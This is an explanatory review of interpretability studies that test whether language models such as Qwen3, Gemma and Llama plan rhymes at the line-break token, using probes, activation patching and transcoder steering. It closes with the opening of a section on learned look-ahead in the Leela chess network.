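Ma and Rui tested the newline in 14 models from the Qwen3, Gemma 3 and Llama 3 families, with 0.6 billion to 70 billion parameters. In all three families, a probe could read the coming rhyme from the newline, but only Gemma 3 27B used the newline to produce it.

The study, presented at a 2026 workshop of the machine-learning conference ICML, uses linear probes and activation patching, and cross-checks the results with steering. It doesn't use transcoders or sparse autoencoders, so a negative result can't be due to a feature those tools failed to capture, as it could be in the Qwen3 and Gemma 2 2B studies. Neither author worked on the earlier rhyme studies, which makes this one of the more independent tests.

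### Reading the rhyme at the newline

Each probe uses the residual stream at one token and one layer to predict the last word of the second line. Ma and Rui used 1,200 couplets and placed probes before and after the line break. They counted how often the probe's top prediction was correct, how often the correct word was among its top five, and how often its prediction rhymed.

In the middle and later layers, probes at the newline or earlier did much better than probes on the words of the second line, although those words are closer to the rhyme. By contrast, on ordinary text from the Pile, a large collection of web pages, books and other documents, accuracy fell steadily as the predicted token got further away. Eight tokens ahead, the probes did no better than guessing from how common each token is.

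The signal at the newline also grew with model size in all three families. The predictability of rhyme is a simpler explanation for this than more planning in larger models. The newline comes just after the line's last word, and if that word is "fright", "night" or "light" is a reasonable guess for the end of the next line. Ordinary text rarely has a word that restricts another word eight tokens later. Comparing couplets with ordinary text therefore shows that couplets are more predictable at a distance, but not that the model has prepared anything. Larger models also tend to have residual vectors with more dimensions, which gives a linear probe more information to use.

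One way to address this is to compare the probe with a predictor that uses only the text. *Narrative Lookahead in LLMs* (Jung, Kim and colleagues, 2026) makes this comparison for stories written by four models with 24 to 32 billion parameters. The probes predicted the type of event, such as a change in a relationship, at least four events ahead, but they beat both main text-only predictors only for the next event. Most of the apparent foresight could therefore have come from what the story so far suggests. For rhyme, the equivalent text-only predictor would be a pronouncing dictionary applied to the last word, and it would probably do well.

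### How a model can store a rhyme without using it

Attention can copy the sound of "fright" to the newline for reasons unrelated to the rhyme. For example, the end of the first line helps the model predict how the second line begins. For the newline to affect the rhyme, an attention head at a later token must read the sound from the newline, and later layers must turn it into scores for rhyming words. If the head reads the sound from "fright" instead, the copy at the newline doesn't affect the rhyme.

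An invented example shows how large the gap can be. Suppose a single number represents the rhyme, with 3 for -ight and −3 for -ear, and both the last word and the newline hold 3. A head near the end of the second line combines them, and the model writes an -ight word if the result is positive:

| Weight on last word | Weight on newline | Result before patching | Result with −3 at the newline | Rhyme after patching |
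|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 0.02 | 2.76 | 2.64 | -ight |
| 0.60 | 0.40 | 3.00 | 0.60 | -ight |
| 0.10 | 0.80 | 2.70 | −2.10 | -ear |

A probe at the newline would be equally accurate in all three cases because the number stored there is the same, but changing that number changes the rhyme only in the last case.

In the middle row, the newline supplies 40% of the signal, but the last word still outweighs it. A negative patching result therefore shows that the newline can't override the last word, not that it contributes nothing. A real model assigns probabilities to words, so a contribution that large would probably produce the other rhyme at least occasionally.

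Studies of other tasks have also found a gap between what probes can read and what the model uses. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) examined image models that count objects. In the final layer, probes could read the count from the parts of the image that contained the objects, but patching those parts did not affect the answer. In the middle layers, patching them changed the answer even though probes recovered little about the count, so a weak probe result is not good evidence that a position is unimportant.

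*Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) found a similar gap among the individual features that a probe relies on. The researchers ranked features by their importance to the probe and by how strongly they affected the model's output. Removing features that ranked highly on both lists changed the output much more often than removing features that mattered only to the probe.

### From "fright" to "fear"

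To find out which position the models use, Ma and Rui wrote pairs of prompts that differ only in the last word of the first line. One prompt contains "She felt a sudden sense of fright", followed by a comma, a line break and the words "and hoped that". The other is the same except that it has "fear" instead of "fright". The test then has three steps:

1. The researchers run the model on the "fear" prompt and save the residual stream at one token and one layer.
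2. They run it on the "fright" prompt, but replace the state at the same token and layer with the saved one.
3. The model finishes the second line 20 times, and they count how many endings rhyme with "fear".

When they patched the last word in an early layer, one completion was "and hoped that someone would appear". The prompt still contained "fright", but the model rhymed with "fear". As with steering at the last word, this is expected whether or not the model plans.

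Patching the newline is more informative. If the model looks back to "fright" only when it needs a rhyme, it should still write an -ight word. An ending such as "appear" would mean that the newline had overridden the last word, which was still "fright".

The other four pairs were "doom" and "dread", "bliss" and "joy", "dark" and "night", and "grief" and "pain". The words in each pair are close in meaning, so imagery is less of a concern than with steering vectors. "Fright" and "fear" suggest much the same scene, so if the ending changes from one rhyme to the other, the topic is unlikely to be the reason.

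The researchers also checked whether disrupting the model's state in any way could produce the same result. They replaced the state at the last word with zeros, or with the state from a sentence about sunny weather and singing birds. Neither replacement produced the other rhyme more than occasionally in the two models they tested, Qwen3 32B and Gemma 3 27B. With the real patch, the "fright" prompt switched to the "fear" rhyme in up to 90% of completions for Qwen and 96% for Gemma. These checks were at the last word, so they support the newline result only indirectly, but general disruption wouldn't be expected to produce the specific rhyme the researchers were counting.

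### Results for 14 models

The table shows how often each model switched to the other prompt's rhyme when the researchers patched every layer at once. Each figure comes from 100 completions, 20 for each of the five pairs, with 95% intervals in brackets.

| Model | Last word patched | Newline patched |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 0.6B | 1% [0–5] | 7% [3–14] |
| Qwen3 1.7B | 15% [9–23] | 2% [1–7] |
| Qwen3 4B | 42% [33–52] | 7% [3–14] |
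| Qwen3 8B | 53% [43–62] | 2% [1–7] |
| Qwen3 14B | 63% [53–72] | 7% [3–14] |
| Qwen3 32B | 76% [67–83] | 1% [0–5] |
| Gemma 3 1B | 37% [28–47] | 1% [0–5] |
| Gemma 3 4B | 78% [69–85] | 0% [0–4] |
| Gemma 3 12B | 90% [83–94] | 0% [0–4] |
| Gemma 3 27B | 85% [77–91] | 67% [57–75] |
| Llama 3 1B | 59% [49–68] | 2% [1–7] |
| Llama 3 3B | 87% [79–92] | 0% [0–4] |
| Llama 3 8B | 79% [70–86] | 0% [0–4] |
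| Llama 3 70B | 75% [66–82] | 2% [1–7] |

The column for the last word mostly reflects how well a model rhymes. Qwen3 14B scored 63%, close to the 60% of couplets that Hanna and Ameisen found it rhymed correctly. Qwen3 0.6B almost never switched rhymes even when the researchers patched the last word, so its newline result is weak evidence about where it keeps a rhyme. In Gemma 3 12B, patching the last word changed the rhyme in 90 of 100 completions and patching the newline changed it in none, which is strong evidence that the newline can't redirect the rhyme in this model.

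Gemma 3 27B is very different from the other models. Patching its newline worked 67% of the time, nearly four-fifths as often as patching its last word, even though the model could still use the original last word.

Ma and Rui write that this is the only model whose newline interval doesn't overlap zero. Their figures don't quite support that, since three Qwen3 models each switched in 7 of 100 completions, with intervals that start at 3%. These effects are small and don't grow with model size, and each model's seven switches could all have come from a single pair of prompts. They might also reflect a minor contribution from the newline, which testing more prompts could confirm or rule out.

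No patch to a tested word in the second line produced the other rhyme. For the Qwen models, this fits the late retrieval that Hanna and Ameisen found, since the model would not yet have retrieved the rhyme sound at "and hoped that".

### The handoff around layer 30

Ma and Rui also patched one layer at a time. In the early layers of Gemma 3 27B, patching the last word changed the rhyme, but patching the newline did not. Around layer 30 of 62, the last word's effect dropped sharply and the newline's rose. Patching the newline worked best at layer 33, where it produced the other rhyme 63% of the time (95% interval: 48% to 78%).

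The researchers call this a handoff. If they change "fright" to "fear" at the last word in layer 10, attention later copies the new rhyme to the newline. By layer 35, the newline already holds -ight, so changing the last word has little effect. Patching the newline works only after the model has copied the rhyme there. If they patch it in layer 10, the original -ight still arrives later.

The other large models show no such change. When the researchers steered Qwen3 32B and Llama 3.1 70B instead of patching them, intervening at the last word remained effective at every layer they tested. These models seem to keep relying on the word itself.

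However, Gemma 3 27B still rhymed well when Maar and colleagues blocked attention to the newline, so the handoff doesn't make the newline indispensable. The model may be able to fall back on the last word. Ma and Rui acknowledge that the newline may influence the rhyme only when researchers insert something there. That seems less likely because the last word loses its influence at about the same layer where the newline gains it, which would be a coincidence if the model normally ignored the newline.

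### Five attention heads

Only attention can bring the rhyme to the newline, so the researchers looked for the heads responsible. They used path patching, which changes only the information that travels along a chosen route. Patching the newline's whole state can't identify the heads, because it changes everything stored there.

To do this, they first computed the state the newline would have if only the selected heads carried the other prompt's rhyme and everything else stayed the same. They then put that state into a run on the original prompt and let the model finish the line. In the "fright" example, the selected heads would give the newline information from "fear", while the rest of the model still worked from "fright". If the line then ends in "appear", those heads were enough to carry the rhyme.

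Ma and Rui ranked the heads by attention weight and tested sets of increasing size. Patching five heads, three in layer 28 and two in layer 30, produced the other rhyme 57% of the time, compared with 63% when they patched the whole state. Patching randomly chosen heads never produced it, nor did patching a control set based on the comma before the line break. Patching the outputs of feed-forward layers at the newline also had no effect.

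These controls are good evidence that a small group of heads carries most of the rhyme, but the exact number is less certain. The rate stayed between 44% and 57% for every set from five to ten heads, and five happened to give the highest result. The rate fell to 32% with 15 heads, which is odd because that set includes the five that worked. Perhaps a partial mixture of the two prompts leaves the newline in a state that doesn't normally occur in the model. The uncertainty range for the 90% figure extends above 100%, which the researchers attribute to the small number of prompts.

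The five heads explain how the rhyme reaches the newline, but not how it gets from there to later words. Maar and colleagues found two heads in Gemma 2 9B that handle this second step. A natural next experiment is to look for similar heads in Gemma 3 27B and test whether disabling them stops the newline from affecting the rhyme.

### Two methods, one model

The researchers checked their patching results with a steering test, in which only one of three large models, Gemma 3 27B, responded at the newline. They computed the steering vectors from 100 lines for each of ten rhyme families and tested them on 20 new prompts per family. They preferred patching as the main method because it needs far less data. But the steering test covers many more lines, so it is better evidence that the effect extends beyond five pairs of prompts.

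Steering also produced higher rates than patching, but patching didn't necessarily miss part of the effect. The researchers steered with a multiplier of 1.5, which can push the newline's state further than any real line would. Patching uses a state the model itself produced, so it gives a better idea of what the newline does at its normal strength.

Maar and colleagues had already steered Gemma 3 27B at the newline, using different lines and the same multiplier. Two separate teams have therefore found the effect in this model, one by steering and the other by steering and patching, which makes it the best-supported newline result in any open model. Both teams also found little or no effect in Qwen3, Llama 3 and the smaller Gemma 3 models.

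The results agree on where the rhyme information is, but they don't show what form it takes. The patched state may include the word "fear", its sound or a chosen rhyme such as "appear". If the newline only holds a copy of "fear", the model could look it up there and improvise the rhyme at the last moment, just as it could from the word itself. The weak word-level steering that Maar and colleagues reported for this model suggests that the newline mostly stores the sound. The patching test also measures only how lines end, so it doesn't show whether the words leading up to the rhyme change to suit it.

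Gemma 2 9B, the other model with a clear newline effect in the earlier steering study, was not among the 14. Patching it would be a useful test because it has fewer parameters than Gemma 3 12B, where the newline had no effect. If patching confirmed the earlier result, size alone could not explain the effect, even among Gemma models. In the smaller Gemma 2 2B, Jacopin found that the newline's state differs with the last word but barely affects the rhyme.

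### Five pairs of prompts

The main weakness of the patching results is the small number of prompts. The 100 completions for each model come from only five pairs, with 20 completions per pair, so they are not independent. The intervals in the table don't account for this and are probably too narrow. For the peak at layer 33, the researchers resampled whole pairs instead and got a wider range, 48% to 78%. The lower end would be unlikely to be that high if one or two pairs had produced all the switches, so the effect seems to be present in most pairs.

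Still, resampling five pairs can't show how the model would behave on a very different sixth pair. All five use common words, and four are about fear, darkness or sadness. Picking the peak from many layers also tends to exaggerate it, although the 67% from patching every layer at once doesn't have that problem. These limitations are unlikely to turn a true rate near zero into 67%, but testing more couplets could change the exact size of the effect and which five heads are identified.

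### Why only Gemma 3 27B?

Size can't be the whole explanation, and the basic dimensions don't explain much either. Qwen3 32B has 64 layers and a residual vector of 5,120 numbers, while Gemma 3 27B has 62 layers and a residual vector of 5,376 numbers.

The models differ in how they tokenize the end of a line. Gemma has separate tokens for the comma and the line break, while Qwen and Llama combine them into a single token, which Ma and Rui also call the newline. Gemma's newline token is therefore the same after a comma, a full stop or no punctuation, which might make it easier for the model to learn a special use for that token.

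Two results count against this explanation. The smaller Gemma 3 models also have a separate newline token, but patching it had almost no effect. The example lines published by Maar and colleagues end without a comma, so Qwen and Llama have nothing to combine with the line break, yet steering at the newline had no pronounced effect in those models. A separate newline token might help, but it is not enough. In Gemma 3 27B, patching the comma itself had almost no effect, so the rhyme does not simply spread to whatever token follows the last word.

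Ma and Rui leave open whether the cause lies in Gemma's architecture or its training. The negative results also apply only to the newline. A larger Llama or Qwen model might prepare a line using the previous line's last word, and patching that word can't distinguish preparation from a late lookup of the rhyme. To tell them apart, researchers would have to check whether the words leading up to the rhyme also change, as the regeneration test does.

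## Small open models and the newline

The 14-model patching study found almost no newline effect in any model with fewer than 27 billion parameters. But in April 2026, Jacopin reported in *What Is the Minimum Architecture for Prolepsis?* that Anthropic's planning-site result reproduced in two much smaller models, Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 1B. He revised the paper in July because the steering had worked at the final prompt token, not at the newline. In September, his second paper tested the newline directly and found no plan there.

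Éric Jacopin, of Cosmic AI in France, worked alone and ran everything on one consumer graphics card with his own software library, candle-mi. His work is therefore about as independent of Anthropic as any of the rhyme studies. The correction came partly from his follow-up experiments and partly from conference reviewers.

### From "about" to "around"

The first paper's main example is a four-line poem. The first two lines end in "night" and "light", and the third is "She wandered in the dark about". The fourth breaks off after "And found a hidden passage", so the next word should rhyme with "about".

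Following Anthropic's method, Jacopin suppressed two features for "-out" words and amplified one for "around", one token position at a time. "Around" doesn't rhyme with "about", so the model was otherwise unlikely to choose it. Its probability stayed near 5 in 100 million for interventions at every position except the last, where it rose to 0.457.

Gemma's graph looks much like the one from Claude's sweep, with a flat line and a single spike. But Claude's spike came at the newline, while Gemma's came at the space after "passage", when only the rhyme word was left. The prompt also supplied the words in between, so Gemma couldn't have changed them to prepare for "around".

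Jacopin repeated the sweep with other prompts and injected words. With this CLT, the probability of the injected word peaked at the final prompt token in 95 of 136 cases, or 70%. Jacopin writes that such rates match the roughly 70% that Anthropic reported for Claude, but Anthropic's figure counts lines that ended in the injected word. In Gemma, the injected word reached a probability of 0.1 in only 9 of the 136 cases.

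### What the July version changed

The first paper's larger claim is about "prolepsis", Jacopin's term for a pattern in which a model commits to an answer in its early layers, attention heads sustain the commitment, and no later layer corrects it. The table compares the April abstract with the July version.

| April 2026 | July 2026 |
|---|---|
| The spike at the planning site "replicates with identical geometry" | The shape replicates, but at the final prompt token; the newline has no effect in these models |
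| CLTs are necessary for observing planning | CLT steering was the only method that worked among those tested |
| Search needs at most 16 layers, and commitment needs more | This is a hypothesis based on two models |
| Prolepsis is a property of the architecture | It recurs in the models tested, on two tasks |

Jacopin also withdrew his finding that three rhyme features were active at Gemma's final prompt token. His code had given the CLT the residual stream from after the feed-forward layer, but the CLT was trained on the stream from before it. With the correct input, all three activations were exactly zero. This error doesn't affect the steering results, because steering adds a feature's decoder vector whether or not the feature is active.

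The July version still claims that specific attention heads carry the planning decision to the output, but this claim deserves more doubt than the paper gives it. Steering had the largest effect on a head in layer 21 of Gemma, reducing its attention to the "planning site" from 0.316 to 0.270. However, the planning site is position 31, the final prompt token, in the sweep, but position 23, the word "about", in the data on heads. One would expect a model that improvises to have a head that attends to the last word. The paper also suggests that the steering in this experiment was at "about", where the sweep found no effect on the probability of "around". If so, the steering changed the heads' attention without affecting the output.

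The evidence on depth is also weak. Jacopin skipped some of Gemma's layers and counted how many of ten couplets rhymed. None rhymed when he skipped layers 22 to 25, which he takes as evidence that the model commits to a rhyme there. But the intact model rhymed only two of the ten, so the drop to zero could easily be chance.

### Finding features by what they write

Jacopin started from the CLT instead of tracing back from a word the model had produced. In the smaller of the two Gemma CLTs, he compared the decoder vector of each of the 425,984 features with the vectors for all 256,768 tokens in the vocabulary. He kept the 287 features whose closest token was a complete English word. He then used a pronouncing dictionary to find 35 groups of rhyming words among these tokens, with 98 words in all.

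He sees the groups as evidence that the features are organised by sound. However, "we", "be" and "three" each have their own feature, and their grouping came from the dictionary. Any long list of common words would contain some that rhyme.

This search favours features like "say rabbit", so failing to steer the rhyme from the newline rules out only the features the search found.

The search also restricts which words Jacopin can inject. They include "around", "that", "can" and "myself". A line of verse seldom ends on "that" or "can", so even a model that plans might have trouble writing a line that leads up to either word.

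Jacopin writes that no tool could build attribution graphs for these CLTs on consumer hardware. This may overstate the obstacle, because the joint review that Lindsey, Nanda and McGrath introduced had already announced CLT support in circuit-tracer, and Jacopin checked his own code against that library. A closer repetition of the original experiment would let Gemma write a line and then trace its last word back towards the newline, but this may need more memory than his graphics card has.

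### Seven combinations and 444 pairs

For the September paper, Jacopin used four base models with 0.6 to 2.6 billion parameters and open CLTs from two developers. He tested seven combinations of model, CLT and rhyme family, with one prompt each. For every combination, he steered at each token in turn, at eight strengths, and recorded the probability of the injected word as the next token. The table gives the highest probability for each combination, in parts per million.

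| Model | CLT features | Rhyme family in the prompt | Without steering | With the best steering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 426,000 in total | -out | 0.048 | 482,000 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 524,000 in total | -ee | 1.1 | 853,000 |
| Qwen3 0.6B | 16,000 per layer | -ation | 0.27 | 9,100 |
| Qwen3 0.6B | 20,000 per layer | -teen | 0.029 | 4.5 |
| Qwen3 1.7B | 20,000 per layer | -teen | 0.11 | 1.8 |
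| Qwen3 0.6B | 20,000 per layer | -ation | 0.27 | 1.5 |
| Qwen3 1.7B | 20,000 per layer | -ation | 0.21 | 0.82 |

Each combination has a single peak, at the final prompt token in six of them and one token earlier in the seventh. The effect is large enough to change the text only in the first two rows, which use the same models and CLTs as the first paper. In the last row, steering multiplied the probability by 3.8 but left it below one in a million.

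Jacopin concludes that the size of the effect depends on the CLT and not on the model. His design can't really separate the two, because one developer's CLTs cover only Gemma and Llama and the other's cover only Qwen3. Qwen3 0.6B is the only model with two different CLTs, and it doesn't settle the question either. With its 16,000-feature CLT, swapping the injected feature for one closer to the target word raised the effect from 3.5 times the baseline to 33,860 times, so the choice of feature can matter as much as the choice of CLT. The best injection strength also varied, from 1 to 25.

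The broader test used 444 pairs, each combining one prompt with one injected feature. Jacopin took them from sweeps he had already run on Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 1B at a fixed strength of 10. He called an effect detectable if the peak was more than ten times the typical level across that sweep. This was true of 247 pairs, and in all of them the peak was at the final prompt token. In the 29 pairs where the highest value fell on a newline, it was never more than 2.6 times the typical level, so these peaks are probably noise.

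This is a very consistent result, although the pairs are less independent than their number suggests, since each CLT had only four prompts.

### Why a peak beside the output is expected

A reviewer objected that the sweep might just show where steering is easiest, since a feature that promotes "around" adds directly to that word's score only at the final prompt token.

The result of the sweep is certain in advance for features in the last layer. No attention layer follows, so nothing these features write at the newline can reach another token. Jacopin notes this but doesn't count how many of the 247 pairs it affects. The number could be large, because many of the features he found in Gemma, including those for "so", "to" and "can", are in the last layer.

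To test how general the pattern is, he replaced the injected feature with random features from the same layer, using ten for each of the three combinations with the largest effects. He then checked where each random feature most increased the probability of its own top word.

| Combination | Random features that peaked at the final prompt token | Highest probability from a random feature | Probability from the real feature |
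|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 10 of 10 | 0.0000036 | 0.48 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 9 of 10 | 0.0029 | 0.85 |
| Qwen3 0.6B | 6 of 10 | 0.0023 | 0.009 |

The remaining random features had no peak. The location of the peak is therefore weak evidence about rhyme or planning, because almost any feature has most of its influence there. The size of the peak is more informative. In Gemma and Llama, the real feature's peak was far larger than any random feature's, while in Qwen3 it was only about four times the largest of ten. Jacopin therefore doesn't count the Qwen3 result as evidence of a specific effect.

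He also injected random vectors of the same length. Neither these vectors nor the random features raised the probability of the original target word above 0.00007. When he ran the procedure on versions of Gemma with random or shuffled weights, the large spike disappeared, so the code doesn't produce it on its own.

Another check used a feature from layer 16 of Gemma. Nine attention layers follow it, so its effect could have travelled from an earlier token, but the effect was still strongest at the final token. The probability there was only 0.00036, so this is a weak test of whether a middle-layer feature can change a rhyme from an earlier token.

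### Which features are active at the newline?

If the line is flat at the newline because the wrong features were steered, the right ones might still be active there. Jacopin looked for them by checking every active feature at the newlines, at two mid-line tokens, and at the final prompt token. He classed a feature as plan-like if its 20 strongest tokens included at least two words from the rhyme family, or if its decoder vector was close to the target word's vector.

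In Gemma, no active feature at the newline was plan-like, compared with 0.28% at the mid-line tokens. In Llama, the rates were 1.02% at the newline and 2.06% mid-line. Jacopin writes that the newline rate never exceeds the mid-line rate, but in his own figures it does for three of the five Qwen3 combinations. The largest gap, 0.76% against 0.69%, is too small to suggest a plan, so his conclusion still holds.

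The census covers one prompt per combination and still judges features by what they write. It also depends on what the CLT has learned. Kat Dearstyne and Kamal Maher ran experiments for *Cross Layer Transcoders Are Incentivized to Learn Unfaithful Circuits*, which argues that CLT training rewards solutions that leave out features from the middle layers. Gemma 3 27B moves its rhyme to the newline in those layers. If the argument is right, a CLT census could miss a plan where it is most likely to be.

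The census showed that the "-out" features Jacopin had been suppressing were inactive at the final prompt token, as were the suppressed features in all seven combinations. Suppressing an inactive feature adds its decoder vector to the model's state with a minus sign, rather than removing anything already there. Anthropic's researchers suppressed "rabbit" features that were active, so none of Jacopin's combinations repeats the suppression half of their experiment.

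### Letting the model write the line

In the sweeps, the prompt stops just before the rhyme word, so the model has nothing to plan. Jacopin therefore ended the prompt at the newline after the third line and steered at that newline while the model wrote the whole fourth line. His software recomputes the full text for every new token, so the steering remained in effect until the line was finished.

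An early version of the experiment used one prompt and 20 lines per condition. A reviewer asked how small an effect this could detect, and the answer was that it could have missed any effect below 40%. Jacopin reran it with up to four prompts for each of four combinations of model and CLT, totaling 8,640 lines. A quarter of these lines were generated with both suppression and injection, and a quarter with no steering.

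Without steering, Gemma's most likely fourth line for the first prompt was "Her heart was filled with doubt." With "around" injected, it was "Around the town, she went about." The injected word appeared at the start of the line, which still rhymed with the original "about". The table compares steered and unsteered lines for all four combinations.

| Model and CLT | Injected word | Steered lines that begin with it | Endings in its rhyme family, unsteered | Endings in its rhyme family, steered |
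|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B, 426,000 features | around | 703 of 720 | 21 | 38 |
| Gemma 2 2B, 2.5 million features | can | 366 of 720 | 0 | 0 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | that | 470 of 540 | 0 | 4 |
| Qwen3 0.6B | myself | 1 of 180 | 0 | 2 |

In Gemma and Llama, the steering clearly changes the next word and has little or no effect on the rhyme. In Qwen3, it barely changes anything, so that row provides very little evidence about planning.

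The rise from 21 to 38 is the only hint that steering changed the rhyme, and some of those lines end on "around" itself. Without them, the counts are 17 and 23, a difference that chance could easily produce. Jacopin goes further and excludes every line that contains "around" anywhere. The count then falls from 17 to 0, and he concludes that steering removes rhymes the model would otherwise have found. But 703 of the 720 steered lines contain "around", so only 17 steered lines remain, and at the unsteered rate fewer than one of them would end in the right rhyme family. Comparing 17 with 23 is fairer, and it shows no clear effect in either direction.

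Jacopin calculates that the experiment would have detected an effect if the rhyme had changed in as few as 1.3% to 6.1% of lines, depending on the combination. The rate reported for Claude is 70%, so an effect that large is very unlikely with these features.

The choice of features weakens the result more than the number of lines does. Gemma's "can" feature is in the last layer, so its activity at the newline can affect the end of the line only through the words the model writes in between. The zero in that row was therefore almost guaranteed, whether or not Gemma plans. Llama's "that" feature has one attention layer after it, and Gemma's "around" feature has three. If these models plan in their middle layers, as Gemma 3 27B seems to, a test of features this late could easily miss it.

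### Replacing the newline's whole state

Jacopin's last experiment avoids these problems because it doesn't use features. He patched the newline at every layer between prompts that differed only in the word that sets the rhyme, as in the 14-model study. Here, that word was the last one in a poem's third line. Gemma 2 2B then wrote the fourth line, which gave 1,260 patched lines from seven pairs of prompts.

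With patching, the fourth line took the other poem's rhyme in 11 cases, compared with 4 without it, a difference small enough that it could be chance. Patching one layer at a time gave 10. The unpatched model kept its own rhyme in 357 cases, or 28%. If the newline determined the rhyme, patching should have switched a large share of those to the other poem's rhyme, but the patched model kept its own rhyme in 384 cases.

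The newline did carry some information about the last word, since its states in the two poems differed slightly. The patch also had a small effect on the start of the line. Gemma began 33 lines with the word it had taken from the other poem, compared with 4 without patching. It seems to use the information in the newline to choose the next word rather than the rhyme.

Jacopin checked that patching a poem with its own state changed nothing, and that patching in a state from a poem with the same rhyme left the rhyme rate roughly unchanged. The checks did not include patching the last word itself, which would show that the method can change a rhyme in this model when applied to the right token. Without that check, Gemma's weak rhyming could explain a small part of the failure.

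The result covers only one model because Llama 3.2 1B rhymed in at most 8% of lines on these prompts, which would have made a changed rhyme hard to detect. The result is still the best evidence in the paper, and it agrees with the results for the smaller models in the 14-model study.

### Are CLTs needed to see planning?

The April claim that CLTs are necessary came from six other methods that had failed to change Gemma's rhyme. The paper calls them residual-stream methods, but at least four of them use CLT features:

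- Jacopin looked for the features that were most active on rhyming prompts and injected them.
- He chose features whose decoder vectors were most similar to the target word.
- He combined these two criteria.
- He held the features from the combined search at a set value over several layers.
- He computed a vector from the difference between two rhyme groups and added it.
- He replaced the state at one token with the state from a poem with another rhyme.

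None of them made the target word the model's top choice. Most of this list is therefore evidence that badly chosen CLT features don't work, and it provides little evidence about whether other tools could.

The comparison also held the six methods to a stricter standard. They had to make the target word the most likely one, while the successful method only had to raise the word's probability. The six methods also injected without suppressing anything. Jacopin points out both differences in an appendix and says they led him to the method that worked.

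He had good reason to expect more from the fifth method, because a vector computed in the same way from prompts about France and Germany changed the answer from "Paris" to "Berlin" with a probability of 39%. With similar vectors for 20 rhyme groups, the probability stayed below 0.5%. He inferred that a model stores facts as directions in the residual stream but rhyme plans in some other form.

The 23-model steering study makes this hard to believe. It used the same kind of vector, without any CLT, and changed the rhyme in every model. However, Jacopin tested whether one particular word came next, while the larger study counted any word in the right rhyme family at the end of a line the model wrote itself. Vectors of this kind may be better at selecting a sound than a particular word. The July version cites the steering study as its reason for limiting the claim to the six methods, although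 its discussion still says that planning "requires CLTs to observe".

Jacopin's later work weakens the claim further. On Llama 3.2 1B, steering with a per-layer transcoder raised the target's probability by 0.99, and a cross-layer transcoder (CLT) raised it by about 0.9. The CLT had seemed to do nothing until he changed how he ranked its features. On Gemma, the same automatic ranking failed with both kinds of transcoder, even though a feature chosen by hand had reached 0.457. Someone who ran only one of these tests could have concluded that CLTs are essential, useless or no better than per-layer transcoders.

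An effect at the final prompt token doesn't show that the model planned at all, so the experiment can't establish the original claim about which tools are needed to observe planning.

### A boundary condition

Jacopin describes the September result as "a boundary condition rather than a refutation". In these models and with these CLTs, the place to change a rhyme is right next to the output, but the result doesn't show what happens in Claude 3.5 Haiku. He considers three explanations: planning at the newline may appear only in larger models, the models may have a plan in a form that his features can't detect, or they may improvise.

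The patching experiment is strong evidence against a hidden plan at Gemma's newline. Size is a plausible reason for the difference from Claude, which Jacopin estimates is a hundred to a thousand times the size of his models. But it can't be the only reason, because patching the newline also failed in a Llama model with 70 billion parameters.

Improvisation is the simplest explanation. Jacopin presented it as a finding in the draft he submitted for review but now treats it as one possibility. This caution seems right, because his experiments test the newline and the final prompt token but not whether the words just before the rhyme set it up. The regeneration test suggested that they do, even in models with 1 billion parameters.

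The smallest model that reproduces all of Anthropic's result, including features for the planned word at the newline, is still unknown. Patching can narrow the search because it works on any open model that fits in memory, and so far it has identified one candidate, Gemma 3 27B. Finding the features in that model will require a different tool from the cross-layer transcoders (CLTs) Anthropic used, because the open CLTs for Gemma 3 only cover models up to 1 billion parameters.

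## Chess: look-ahead in Leela and its extension to longer lines

Unlike Claude 3.5 Haiku, the Leela chess network is public. Chess puzzles also have a known best line, so researchers know which future moves to look for. *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (Jenner, Kapur and colleagues, 2024) found that the network's choice of move can depend on information about the move it would play on its following turn. *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (Cruz, 2025) examined the same network and found weaker signs of look-ahead to later moves.

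### A network that plays without searching

Leela Chess Zero, one of the strongest chess engines, normally combines a neural network with a search through many possible continuations. Jenner and colleagues left out the search and studied only the policy network, which assigns a probability to every legal move in a given position in a single pass. A bot that played without search, using a slightly smaller Leela network, reached ratings above 2600 on the chess site Lichess, below the best human players but far above most amateurs.

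The network is a transformer with 109 million parameters and 15 layers, each with 24 attention heads. Leela has one position per square of the board, whereas a language model has one per token. Attention can carry information between any two of the 64 squares. To score a move, the network combines the final states of the square the piece leaves and the square where it lands (the target square). Jenner and colleagues guessed that the network might also store future moves on the squares those moves involve.

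Learning look-ahead would have helped the network in training, because it was rewarded for matching the choices of an earlier Leela model that used search. But the network could also have learned to match them using a large collection of rules of thumb.

Leela originally received the last eight positions of the game. The researchers fine-tuned it to play equally well from the current position alone, so that they could alter a position without inventing a history for it. This version carries nothing over from one turn to the next, so a future move can only affect the move Leela is choosing now. In the rhyme experiments, by contrast, a planned word should appear later in the output.

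### Choosing the puzzles

Jenner and colleagues started with 900,000 Lichess puzzles. Each has one winning move and a principal variation, which is the best line of play for both sides. They count each side's moves separately, so the first and third moves belong to the player and the second is the opponent's reply. They kept a puzzle if it met three conditions:

- A much weaker network, with 390,000 parameters, gave each of the player's moves a probability of at most 10%.
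- Leela gave each of those moves at least 50%.
- The weaker network gave the opponent's reply at least 50%, so the line was close to forced.

About 22,500 puzzles remained, or 2.5%. Cruz, who reused this set, reports stricter limits of 5% and 70% for the weaker network, so anyone rebuilding the set should check the published code.

### Knight to g6

In the paper's main example, White wins in three moves:

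1. White moves a knight to g6, where a pawn can take it.
2. Black takes the knight with the pawn, the only legal reply.
3. White moves a rook from d4 to h4, which is checkmate.

Without the third move, White has lost a knight for nothing. If Leela chooses the sacrifice because of the checkmate, it should hold some information, perhaps at the h4 square, about the rook's move.

To test this with activation patching, the researchers needed a second position in which the sacrifice fails for a reason that is easy to miss. They generated a few hundred small changes to each position, such as adding or removing a pawn, and kept those that lowered Leela's probability for the original move below 10%. They then chose the one that least affected the weaker network. In the example, the change is at h6, where a piece would block the rook's path up the board from h4, so the sacrifice would no longer lead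 to mate.

They then ran Leela on the original position, but replaced the state of one square at one layer with its state from the altered position. In the early layers, replacing the state of h6 had the largest effect, because that was the only square that differed in the input. In the late layers, the largest effect was at g6, whose state the network uses to score the knight's move. Both results are expected whether or not Leela looks ahead. In the middle layers, however, h4 became important, although the rook hadn't moved there yet.

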